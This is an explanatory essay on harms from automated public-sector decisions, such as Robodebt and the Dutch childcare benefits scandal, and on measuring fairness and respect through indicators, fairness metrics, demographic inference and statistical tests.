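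Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no other income. Their yearly earnings of $26,000 average $1,000 a fortnight. Under simplified, invented rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
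| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $50 | $50 |
| False overpayment | None | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, raising it to $6,435. This person and their employer both reported the income truthfully. The error arises only when the software treats an annual total as evidence about particular fortnights.

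If the employer had supplied the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the $26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But those dates were not always reliable, and even correct dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, government data showed that almost nobody who earned money while on benefits had completely stable earnings.

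In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it was ample reason to stop and find out. The department launched the scheme anyway. Averaging error was not an emergent property of the scheme, because a test had exposed it before launch.

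### How the four steps worked in Robodebt

Before Robodebt, staff had used income averaging in limited circumstances, often after the person agreed that it reflected their real income. They also examined files and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the tax office's figures became the main evidence of income, and the department could raise a debt from them without confirmation from the employer or the person.

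According to passages from the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the plan first targeted 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, or about 289,000 a year. Staff had been reviewing about 20,000 a year. The projected savings depended on doing most of the work online, with as little human involvement as possible.

People then had to disprove a debt using evidence that could be five years old. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that anyone without payslips for the period could not prove the debt wrong. In a 2015 pilot involving 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, far more than the department had assumed. The software would fall back on averaging for these people.

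This also made the scheme's results hard to interpret. About 80% of the initial letters from the second half of 2016 led to a debt, and critics described the remaining 20% as an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the 80% included debts that averaging had created.

Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, helps explain why so many people accepted the results. That may be true of some managers, but it doesn't explain the behaviour of frontline staff well. A whistle-blower reported that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence that the person or employer had already provided. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, did not trust the output but had no authority to stop it. She raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to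 the head of the department in January 2017.

In February 2017, the government added a manual step before averaging. This put a person back into the process but did not change what that person was supposed to do. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

Members of an appeals tribunal could cancel a person's debt, but they could not stop the department from averaging incomes. In March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal and kept averaging other people's incomes. Two departments also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints that year. One withheld 2014 legal advice that the method might be unlawful, then handed it over with a false assurance that the scheme had changed in response to the advice.

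Some newer programmes may limit reviewers even further. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) on automated decisions about vulnerable Australians, a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, a person could win a review and still face the rule they objected to.

### What Robodebt did to people

The government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone in November 2019 and closed the scheme in June 2020. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Commission wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals".

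BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme. One was that of Rhys Cauzzo, aged 28. The department had learned in 2015 that he suffered from depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. The file that stood in for him should therefore have carried a "vulnerability indicator", meant to make staff handle a case with more care, but it did not.

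Robodebt was simple automation with no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission calling it "extremely rigid", because the rules would stay in place until a person changed them. Murray and colleagues consider its harms entirely predictable for the same reason.

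The case still illustrates how automated decisions dehumanise people, because none of the four steps depends on how the software reaches its result. More advanced software could make a result harder to disprove. Someone with payslips and a calculator can show where averaging went wrong, but cannot recalculate a risk score without access to the model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits system did use such scores. Working parents can receive advance payments towards childcare costs, and the tax authority later checks whether they were entitled to the money. For more than a decade, until 2019, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far more money back than was fair.

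Much of the harm came from the way officials applied the law. If a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, or could not produce a document, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and underpaid the nursery by €200 might owe the full €10,000. Officials could also label a parent's conduct as intentional or grossly negligent, which shut the parent out of ordinary repayment plans. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

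From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores, so they examined a family's papers without knowing why the model had flagged the application.

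An invented example shows how the scoring and the harsh rule could combine. Suppose 5% of applications in each group, Dutch and non-Dutch parents, contain a small error, and errors are unrelated to the score. If the model selects 10% of Dutch applications and 30% of non-Dutch ones for review, officials will find about 5 errors per 1,000 Dutch applicants and 15 per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. All these findings are correct, but non-Dutch families lose a year's benefit three times as often.

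Families could also come under suspicion without the model, because fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to the families who used them. Removing nationality from the model would therefore not have prevented the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

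### Experiments on how people feel

People in both scandals faced false or excessive debts, so it is impossible to tell from these cases how much of their distress came from automation. Experiments can separate the effect of automation from the effect of the outcome by keeping the outcome the same and varying whether a person or an automated system makes the decision.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants' Perceptions* reports three such experiments. In the first, 249 people read an advert from an invented company and imagined applying. Half read that AI software would evaluate their CV and select candidates automatically, and half read that the company's HR team would do the screening. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how far the company would treat them as an object or a tool. Ratings were about 0.74 points higher in the software group.

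The second and third experiments, with 210 people and 392 American job seekers, added an email that either accepted or rejected the applicant. Participants who imagined being assessed by software again gave higher ratings, by about 0.76 and 0.58 points. The researchers did not detect any effect of the outcome on this gap, and it remained when they controlled for how fair participants thought the process was. So even people who imagined being accepted by software could feel that the company saw them as a thing.

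The advert's wording makes the size of the effect uncertain. It described an "in-depth screening" by the HR team but only automatic selection by the software, so participants may have been reacting partly to how much care each method seemed to involve. A version with in-depth screening by software and a quick glance by a recruiter would separate the effect of apparent care from the effect of automation.

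Automated management may also affect how people expect others to see them. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2023) reports five preregistered studies. In the first, 229 full-time American workers described their status at work, then imagined an algorithm replacing their boss, and expected other people to respect them less if that happened. Later studies traced this to an assumption that algorithms can manage only simple tasks, so anyone working under one must have an undemanding job.

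In the last study, the researchers built a working manager from GPT-3, an early large language model, that gave participants instructions, feedback and pay incentives during a creative brainstorming task. The loss of perceived status persisted. Testing a working manager makes the finding more convincing than if it were based only on imagined jobs, though a brief task is very different from months under an automated manager. The assumption behind the effect may weaken as people see algorithms manage harder work.

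*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which participants read invented cases where a human or an AI made a medical decision that was good or bad for the patient. Some cases involved a diagnosis, such as skin cancer, and others the allocation of a scarce resource, such as a ventilator. Participants saw the AI as more dehumanising than the human, whatever the outcome. But their judgements of whether the patient was treated respectfully depended more on the decision-maker in diagnosis cases and more on the outcome in allocation cases.

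### When people prefer the algorithm

Some people don't expect a person to treat them better than an algorithm would. In one experiment, unemployed American women choosing who would evaluate their job prospects were more likely to pick an algorithm when the alternative was a man than when it was a woman. Two further experiments found the same pattern in imagined decisions about hiring and career development. In the second of these, the women's preference was linked to how objective they thought the algorithm was compared with the human.

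These results do not mean that women generally prefer algorithms, because the comparison was between two human alternatives. They also reflect what women expected, which may differ from what an algorithm would do. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a CV-screening tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", although the company said it had never used the tool to evaluate applicants. Still, the women's choices make sense. Someone who expects prejudice from an interviewer may prefer an evaluator that cannot see her, and may feel protected by the impersonality that other people find dehumanising.

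Human officials also dehumanise people, and did so long before computers. Haslam's review covers doctors who distance themselves from dying patients to cope with their own distress, and standardised school tests that critics say treat pupils as passive. In Australia, ministers promised to crack down on welfare recipients and blurred the difference between fraud and honest mistakes, although the Commission heard that fraud was minuscule. Portraying people as cheats denies them moral sense, which in Haslam's terms is closer to the animalistic form of dehumanisation, and the software then processed these people as objects.

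This argument persuasively counters the idea that adding a person to the process restores dignity, since a clerk who must read out the computer's answer is no improvement on the computer. But human and automated decisions still differ. The Australian staff who used to contact people and examine their files could discover that a figure was misleading, and Taylor noticed the scheme's faults because she was still trying to work that way. A rule in software applies to every case until somebody changes it, however many people point out the same mistake.

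The experiments are weak evidence about this choice because the human decision-makers in them had no queue, no savings target and no orders to accept a computer's result. A fairer experiment would compare an automated system that has a working appeal process with an overworked official whose decisions have no working appeal. Many people might prefer the automated system.

### Feeling dehumanised and being wronged

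Feeling dehumanised and being wronged often go together, but either can occur without the other. An applicant whom software correctly selects for interview may feel like a number despite losing nothing they were owed. The feeling still matters, and in the CV experiments, people who rated the company as more dehumanising also found it less attractive and were more inclined to speak badly of it. But an employer could reduce that feeling with a friendlier letter, without changing the selection process.

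People can also be wronged by an automated decision without feeling disrespected, and these cases are easier to overlook. Some people who received a Robodebt notice presumably assumed that the government's figure was right and paid money they did not owe. A survey of how respected they felt might have found nothing wrong. A Dutch parent who had made a real mistake might have accepted the demand without learning that their file had been selected partly because of their nationality. People also tend to feel less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, so their feelings are an even less reliable guide to whether they were wronged.

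Whether an office has wronged someone depends on whether the decision was lawful and correct, whether the person could see and answer the evidence, and whether their answer reached somebody who could act on it. These facts do not depend on how the person feels. In Robodebt, an investigator could have established most of them from the department's files without interviewing any claimants. Interviews were necessary to find out how the letters had affected the people who opened them.

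## Turning stated values into things that can be measured

An investigator could have found most of Robodebt's wrongs in the department's files, but only by knowing what to look for, which a promise of "fairness" or "respect" does not specify. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) found little documentation of how ethics measures for AI relate to the harms users experience, or of what thresholds should change a design or deployment decision.

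### From a value to an action

An *indicator* is a quantity an organisation tracks to represent one of its stated values. It has no effect unless somebody is required to act on it. The table traces the steps from each value to an indicator and a required action for an imaginary benefits office that promises "equal treatment" and "respect", and uses a model to choose claims for investigation. All the entries are proposals, and the thresholds are illustrative and not based on research.

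| | Equal treatment | Respect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about people | Blameless claimants run the same risk of investigation whatever their group | Anyone the office refuses can put their case to somebody able to change the decision |
| Indicator | False positive rate | Working days between asking for such a person and speaking to one |
| Unit of analysis | Blameless claimants in each group, over six months | Every refused person who asks, including those who give up |
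| Threshold | One group's rate is more than 1.25 times another's | More than 10% wait longer than five days |
| Owner | A named manager who has no savings target | The head of the decisions team |
| Action | Stop sending the model's flags to investigators until a review finds the cause | Keep paying existing claimants until they have had the conversation |

The claim matters most, because "equal treatment" could also mean equal waiting times or identical forms. The claim should describe what happens to people, since a model can score well while the office using it treats them badly.

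The unit of analysis can change the result a good deal. Social Security Scotland, which pays benefits in Scotland, surveyed its clients in 2023-24. According to Scottish Housing News' *Social Security Scotland paid £1.9bn in support to people in 2023-2024*, 90% of respondents who had received a payment called their overall experience good or very good. Craven (2025), the agency's chief operating officer, gave the figure for all respondents as eight in ten. If, say, 80% of respondents had received a payment, only about 40% of the others can have rated their experience that highly. An office that wants to know whether it treats people with respect when it turns them down needs the figure for those who received no payment.

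Scottish law also provides a good example of a threshold with an action attached. A claimant who disputes a decision can ask the agency for a *re-determination*, meaning a fresh decision. The Scottish Government explains that if the agency misses the legal deadline, the claimant can appeal to a tribunal without waiting any longer, even if no manager acts on the breach.

### How IEEE 7000 derives requirements from values

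IEEE 7000-2021 is an engineering standard for building values into a system's design. Its international edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022). Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe the process roughly as follows:

1. Ask a wide range of affected people three questions about the system in widespread use. What good and harm would it do? How would it affect people's character? Which of the project team's own principles would it put at stake?
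2. Sort the answers into *core values*, such as privacy, and *value qualities*, the specific things that support or undermine them, such as informed consent. Add any that the law or the philosophical literature recognises but nobody mentioned.
3. Have the organisation's leaders and representatives of the affected people rank the core values, and check the ranking against the law.
4. Turn each pair of core value and quality into an *ethical value requirement*, with a testable threshold where possible.
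5. List the threats that could prevent the organisation from meeting each requirement, and design a control for each threat.
6. Record the whole chain in a *Value Register*. If a value fails in use, or an unexpected one appears, start a new round of analysis.

At the benefits office, the core value might be respect, and the quality might be a fair hearing. The requirement would be the five-day limit in the table. One threat is that callers reach contractors who can only read out the decision, and the control is to employ enough officers with the authority to change it. The standard explicitly allows organisational requirements of this kind. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a shop whose app lets customers call for help, a feature that is useless unless the shop hires enough staff to answer.

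The first step can reveal values that a ready-made list would miss. When students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop, a group that had read a list of values named privacy as the main ethical issue. A group that visited the shop and talked to customers found that the customers cared more about getting help than about privacy. The third step limits how far the office can follow such preferences, because privacy is a legal right.

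The organisation still has to make the hardest choices. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that the process does not prescribe what is ethical, gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness, and cannot guarantee an ethical system. An office could follow every step and still have to choose for itself between the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. The standard is also less suitable for products without a definite context of use, so it fits a chatbot that gives medical advice better than a general-purpose model.

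There is little evidence that the process works. Spiekermann and Winkler report that it uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development, but the figure comes from case studies by Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. It also counts harms that people thought of during design and doesn't measure whether the finished systems did less damage.

### Choosing a measure of equal treatment

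The imaginary office investigates people, so flagging a blameless claimant does harm. This narrows the choice of measure, but several remain. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing bias, recommends both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate for punitive systems. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) also includes the false positive share in its framework. These measures can conflict when base rates differ between groups, so the office has to decide which harm it most wants to distribute equally.

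Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 claimants. Group A has 100 claims with errors and group B has 400. The model wrongly flags 45 people in each group and correctly flags 55 in A and 135 in B.

| Harm the office wants to equalise | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burden of needless investigations on a whole community | False positive share | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| The risk to a person who has done nothing wrong | False positive rate | 5% | 7.5% |
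| The chance that a flagged person is blameless | False discovery rate | 45% | 25% |

The same model is even-handed by the first measure, harder on B by the second and harder on A by the third.

The false positive share suits harms that spread through a community, for example when people stop claiming because they know so many neighbours who were needlessly investigated. Amsterdam chose it to spread the burden evenly. The false discovery rate matters most when staff treat a flag as proof. If the office stopped payments as soon as the model flagged a claim, 45% of the people in group A who lost their money would have done nothing wrong. If a flag only led to a quick look at the file, a high false discovery rate would mostly waste staff time.

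The false positive rate best matches a promise of equal treatment, because it compares only people who filled in their forms correctly. The false positive share also depends on how many people made mistakes. In the example, B passes on that measure only because many of its members made mistakes, but a claimant in B who filled in the form correctly is still one and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in A.

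To calculate the rate, the office must check a random sample of unflagged claims. If fewer than 10% of claims in every group contain errors, it can skip this step and use the false positive share, which would be at least 90% of the rate and show nearly the same gap between groups.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves a measure of unfairness. In one of its cases, a positive decision gives the person a benefit and the disadvantaged group has more false positives, so equalising the rates would mean raising the bar for that group and helping fewer of its members. This is a strong objection to using the measure everywhere, but a weaker one here, where a false positive means a needless investigation. It still gives the office good reason to respond to a breach of the threshold by looking for the cause, since different base rates could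 produce the gap without any fault in the model.

If the office used a similar model to find people who were missing out on benefits, the people it overlooked would suffer the main harm. Rodolfa and colleagues faced this situation in Los Angeles, where the City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare social service plans for 150 people likely to return to the criminal justice system. Someone wrongly selected would lose little, because the plan would take effect only if they had a new case. The researchers therefore compared groups on *recall*, the share of people with a new case whom the programme would reach. On past data, choosing the 150 people with the highest scores left Hispanic people under-represented. Equalising recall would have reduced the share of correct selections only from 72.7% to 70.7%. The City Attorney's Office could also have kept all 150 and added people from under-represented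 groups, for a total of 218. Rodolfa and colleagues regarded the choice between such options as a policy decision.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that organisations need to justify their choice of metrics. A benefits office could do this in a page, naming the harm, the people who suffer it and the measures it rejected. It should write that page before it has any results, when nobody knows which measure will make the office look best.

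### Signs of respect

Respect is harder to measure, but some public bodies try. Social Security Scotland's *Measuring Our Charter* lists 65 measures of whether the agency and the government keep their published promises, which include treating people with dignity, fairness and respect. Officials designed the original list with people who had used the benefits system. The measures include the share of clients who felt that staff trusted them, listened to them and treated them kindly. The list describes ideals such as "Clients receive good service" but doesn't set the scores that would count as meeting them.

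Changing Realities (2026), a project that interviews claimants over time, reports that its Scottish participants generally agree the system has treated them with more dignity and respect since Scotland took over some benefits. This is an encouraging sign about the agency, but it does not show which of the 65 measures would fall if treatment got worse.

People can be wronged without feeling it, so the benefits office should also track facts about how it handles disputes. The four signs below are proposals. Some are similar to measures on the Scottish list, but publishing a measure every year does not test whether it tracks respect.

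Organisations can measure how long it takes people to reach someone with the power to change a decision. Social Security Scotland measures average call waiting times, but a caller can get through in a minute to a clerk who has no such power. The measured time should end only when the person speaks to somebody who can change the result. The measure must also count people who give up as failures. If 90 people get through in two days and ten never do, the average for those who succeeded is still two days.

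**The share of appeals that succeed** is on the Scottish list, but it is ambiguous. A low share could mean that first decisions are good or that reviewers rarely admit mistakes. Complaints have the same problem. DWP, the British government's benefits department, upheld or partly upheld four in ten of the complaints it closed in the last quarter of 2025, but about three in ten for disability services (DWP, 2026). The lower figure could reflect better service or a harsher view of complaints.

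**Reversals by group.** Suppose the office refuses 1,000 people in each of groups A and B, and 100 refusals in each group are wrong. In A, 60 of the wrongly refused people appeal and win, and another 60 people appeal and lose. In B, 20 win and 20 lose. Half of all appeals succeed in both groups, but 80 people in B still have a wrong refusal, compared with 40 in A. The number of reversals is also misleading, because B has fewer, which makes its first decisions look more accurate. To find the difference, the office has to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Such refusals may well be common where appealing is hard. Citizens Advice Scotland's *Insights into Adult Disability Payment* (2026) reports that long and complex disputes leave people overwhelmed.

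**An office can measure whether people can say why it refused them.** Social Security Scotland asks clients whether it explained its decision in a way they understood. A stricter measure would be to ask a sample of refused people to give the reason in their own words, then compare their answers with their files. Someone who is sure they understood may still have the reason wrong, and would then appeal on the wrong grounds or not at all.

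### How indicators fail

An overall figure can hide poor treatment of a minority. DWP reported 87% customer satisfaction in 2024/25. In principle, an office could match that figure even if one group made up 5% of its customers and only 40% of that group were satisfied, as long as about 89.5% of everyone else were. DWP warns that some ethnic groups in its survey are so small that a real difference could go undetected. An office should therefore report "too few people to tell" separately from "no difference".

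Managers can also meet a target by making people worse off, as happened with some ads under Meta's system. In the fraud example, the benefits office could close the gap in false positive rates by raising A's rate to 7.5% and needlessly investigating about 22 more people. The simplest protection is to also require that no group's rate rises. The share of successful appeals needs similar protection, because an office can improve it by making appeals so difficult that only people with very strong cases persist.

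*Fairness Theatre* (2026) applies a broader test to software that predicts which students will struggle. It examines how each fairness correction redistributes errors, to see whether the correction is a real improvement or only changes which students are affected. If the model wrongly predicts that a struggling student will succeed, that student never appears on an adviser's list, so a correction that adds such errors could look successful to everyone using the software.

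### Whether to question the purpose first

An indicator can also be sound even when the system's purpose is flawed. If Robodebt had produced false debts at the same rate in every group, it would have passed a test of equal treatment and still demanded money that people did not owe.

Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen a system's objective may certify an unequal policy. They therefore want a "power test" alongside the fairness test, to cover questions such as who set the objective. Otherwise, an institution can engage in what they call *bias laundering*, turning a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, testing the system against that target, and presenting the result to the public with the authority of an audit. They would also ask who benefits from a system and who is burdened by it, since an office can save money by leaving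 claimants to gather the documents and fight the appeals. They want affected communities to have a say in the objective before deployment.

Hans de Zwart's reaction to Amsterdam's Smart Check shows why a fairness test alone may not be enough. The Pulitzer Center reports that he nearly fell out of his chair when he saw the plan to have an algorithm evaluate every welfare applicant for potential fraud. Equalising false positive shares would not have addressed the concerns of somebody who thought the city should not score all its applicants.

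Monitoring still needs something fixed to measure. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that an audit requires a quantifiable specification, and that without one, auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, as they did over COMPAS. They want continuous monitoring that triggers intervention when the risk of a violation passes a set threshold. An office that reopened the question of purpose every month could not run such a system, and its managers could change the measure whenever the results were bad.

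The reply is right about monitoring, but the question of purpose remains just as urgent. A precise specification would have made the COMPAS audits consistent with each other, but it could still have been the wrong one. The two positions are compatible if the office decides the purpose first and then keeps the measure unchanged between reviews. The first review should come before the office buys anything. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a telemedicine company whose managers were reluctant to change course because they had already fixed the product's business purpose.

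Later reviews can follow a timetable, but a serious breach should bring the next one forward. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises that when a system deviates from its goals, its developers should change how they formulate the problem, as well as the data. Scotland reviews its charter and measures every five years, which is a long interval for an office whose software may change every few months. According to Social Security Scotland's *Measuring Our Charter 2024-25*, the agency no longer uses the original list for reporting. When a benefits office replaces an indicator, it should calculate the old and new versions side by side for at least a year, so that a change of definition isn't mistaken for an improvement.

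## Detecting a widening gap in live data

Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in one public employment agency's system shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. *Applied and Filtered* found no record that anyone had retrained or corrected the system, which was also shortlisting fewer people overall. When both rates fall, the gap can shrink even if the ratio between them stays the same. For example, if the system shortlisted 20% of one sex and 13.5% of the other at first, and 4% and 2.7% at the end, the gap would shrink just as much, but the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) would stay at 0.675. An organisation that tracks the gap should therefore record both rates too.

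Errors can also enter earlier, when the organisation records who belongs to which group.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking people is the most direct method, but *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes that many technology platforms do not collect race or ethnicity, or have it for only a small fraction of their users. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted American lenders' collection of such data to prevent deliberate discrimination.

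Missing answers distort the results when the people who answer fare differently from those who don't. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the 500 graduates who apply from group B and 20% of the 500 non-graduates, so the group's true selection rate is 35%. If 80% of the graduates but only 20% of the non-graduates state their group, the employer will calculate a rate of 44% (220 of 500). If education alone determines who answers, the employer can correct this by counting each graduate who answered 1.25 times and each non-graduate who answered five times. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes a harder case in hiring, where members of a minority may be less likely to answer because of their group. Correcting for that requires assumptions that the employer cannot check from its own data.

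An organisation can instead infer race from name and address. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood contains 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inferred race from names and locations to detect racial disparities in car loans.

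*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) gives an example in which such guesses hide a disparity. The simulation used two ads aimed at 30,000 people, half of whom BISG had labelled Black and half white. Based on error rates from North Carolina's voter records, about half of the people labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those labelled white were Black. One ad was neutral. The simulated platform showed the second ad 13% less often to Black people and 13% more often to everyone else.

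| Data the auditor uses | Black share of neutral ad's audience | Black share of skewed ad's audience | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 50% | 43% | 0.07 | 4.07 |
| Inferred race | 50% | 48% | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| Inferred race, corrected | 33% | 28% | 0.06 | 3.73 |

The last column measures how large the gap is compared with what chance would produce. The researchers called a skew significant only if this value was above 1.64, so the auditor who used inferred race would have found no significant skew.

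The gap shrinks because each label covers a mixture of people. If a share a of the people labelled A belong to B, and a share b of the people labelled B belong to A, then:

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

When a is 0.50 and b is 0.14, only 36% of the gap remains, close to the simulated result. The correction uses the known error rates to reverse this calculation.

The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to how the system treats people. If so, bad labels can hide a gap but cannot create one. Real data may not meet this assumption. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes exaggerated disparities. Their correction ignores uncertainty in the error rates, and they have not tried it on real ads.

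Some of the loss comes from assigning each person to a single group, which counts someone with a 55% chance of being Black as entirely Black. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) compared this practice with keeping the probabilities, using census-based records of 30,162 people. Assigning everyone to their most likely race removed more than half the signal in one comparison and about a tenth in another. Keeping the probabilities avoids that loss, but they must still be accurate for the people they describe.

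Leaving out people whose group is unknown can also cause harm. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a US state agency's Google ads for a website that helps small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google had shown the ads more to users it labelled male. Google also labels some users "unknown", and advertisers cannot target them directly. These users are more likely to be non-binary or to have a small online footprint, which correlates with low socioeconomic status.

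Dividing the whole budget between campaigns for men and for women would have excluded users whose gender was unknown. The researchers designed a split that still included these users, and it reduced the skew and cost less than targeting everyone by gender. A benefits office could likewise treat "unknown" as a separate group and track its selection rate alongside those of the other groups.

### When EU law allows sensitive data

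The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not in this category, so an organisation can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. Providers had to show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

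An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), has since widened the permission (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. The proposal covered organisations that provide or use any AI system or model, with appropriate safeguards, according to a Council of the EU summary. Mondaq reports that EU data protection authorities raised concerns about this provision in January 2026 and said that the reform must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

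Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the final law extends the legal basis for "certain bias-detection processing". This does not give an office general permission to collect people's ethnicity, so it should first check the law's conditions, particularly those of Article 4a, which ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* identifies as the provision on bias. Keeping weekly totals by group instead of individual records would make any duty to delete data easier to meet.

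### Outcomes that arrive late or never

An office knows its selection rates as soon as the system makes its decisions. Error rates take longer, because somebody must first find out which decisions were wrong.

Suppose a benefits office flags 100 people in each of groups A and B in January, and 40 of the flags in each group are wrong. Investigators confirm the 60 correct flags in each group within a month but take longer to clear blameless people, especially in group B, where interviews often require an interpreter. By the end of February, they have cleared 20 people in A and 10 in B. Among closed cases, the false discovery rate is 25% in A (20 of 80) and 14% in B (10 of 70), although the true rate is 40% in both.

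The office can avoid this mistake by comparing people flagged in the same month, and only after it has closed nearly all their cases. Until then, it can track selection rates and the number of open cases in each group. A growing backlog in one group is itself a problem.

Because of selective labels, the office never learns some outcomes, so it must also check a random sample of the people its system did not flag. Successful help can also make a prediction look wrong, as when a hospital gives extra care to a patient with a high predicted risk of readmission and the patient stays well. If the extra care works better for one group, the model will look less accurate for that group.

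### How many people a comparison needs

The *two-proportion z-test* compares a gap with the variation that chance would produce. If p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates of two groups with n₁ and n₂ people, and p is the rate for both groups together, then:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If there is no real difference, z will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

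Suppose an employer selects 50% of group A and 39% of group B, with 100 applicants in each. The combined rate is 44.5%, the standard error of the difference is 0.070, and z is about 1.6, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. With 200 applicants in each group, the standard error falls to 0.050 and z rises to 2.2, which is statistically significant. The impact ratio is 0.78 in both cases and fails the four-fifths rule.

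A result below 1.96 is not evidence of equal treatment. If the true rates are 50% and 39%, a test with 100 people in each group will miss the gap about two times in three. The employer needs about 320 people in each group to detect it 80% of the time.

Measuring error rates requires even larger groups, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people in a group. If 10% of claims contain errors, a miss rate for 200 claims is based on only about 20 of them. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested methods for auditing medical models on simulated patients with 16 diseases. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 0.113 and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 true cases, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more, and a non-significant result did not rule out smaller ones.

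Very small groups can also produce large gaps. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) calculated the largest difference in error rates between any two racial groups in COMPAS data. For one model it was 1.0, the highest possible value. The test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the difference fell to 0.296.

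Dropping small groups makes the figures steadier but leaves those groups unmonitored. Ferrara instead proposes a separate statistical method for small groups and marks a "no-power zone", where there are too few people to establish a disparity. An office can combine several months of data for such groups, but it will then take longer to notice a change.

Data shortages are common in practice. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of software used in approving medical treatment, found small differences by sex, age and socioeconomic status. Its comparisons by race were less conclusive because the samples were small and some records lacked demographic data.

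### Testing many groups at once

An office that compares many groups will probably find a "significant" gap even if it treats them all alike. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Merging groups reduces the number of tests, but pooled figures can hide disparities, as they did for employers using pymetrics.

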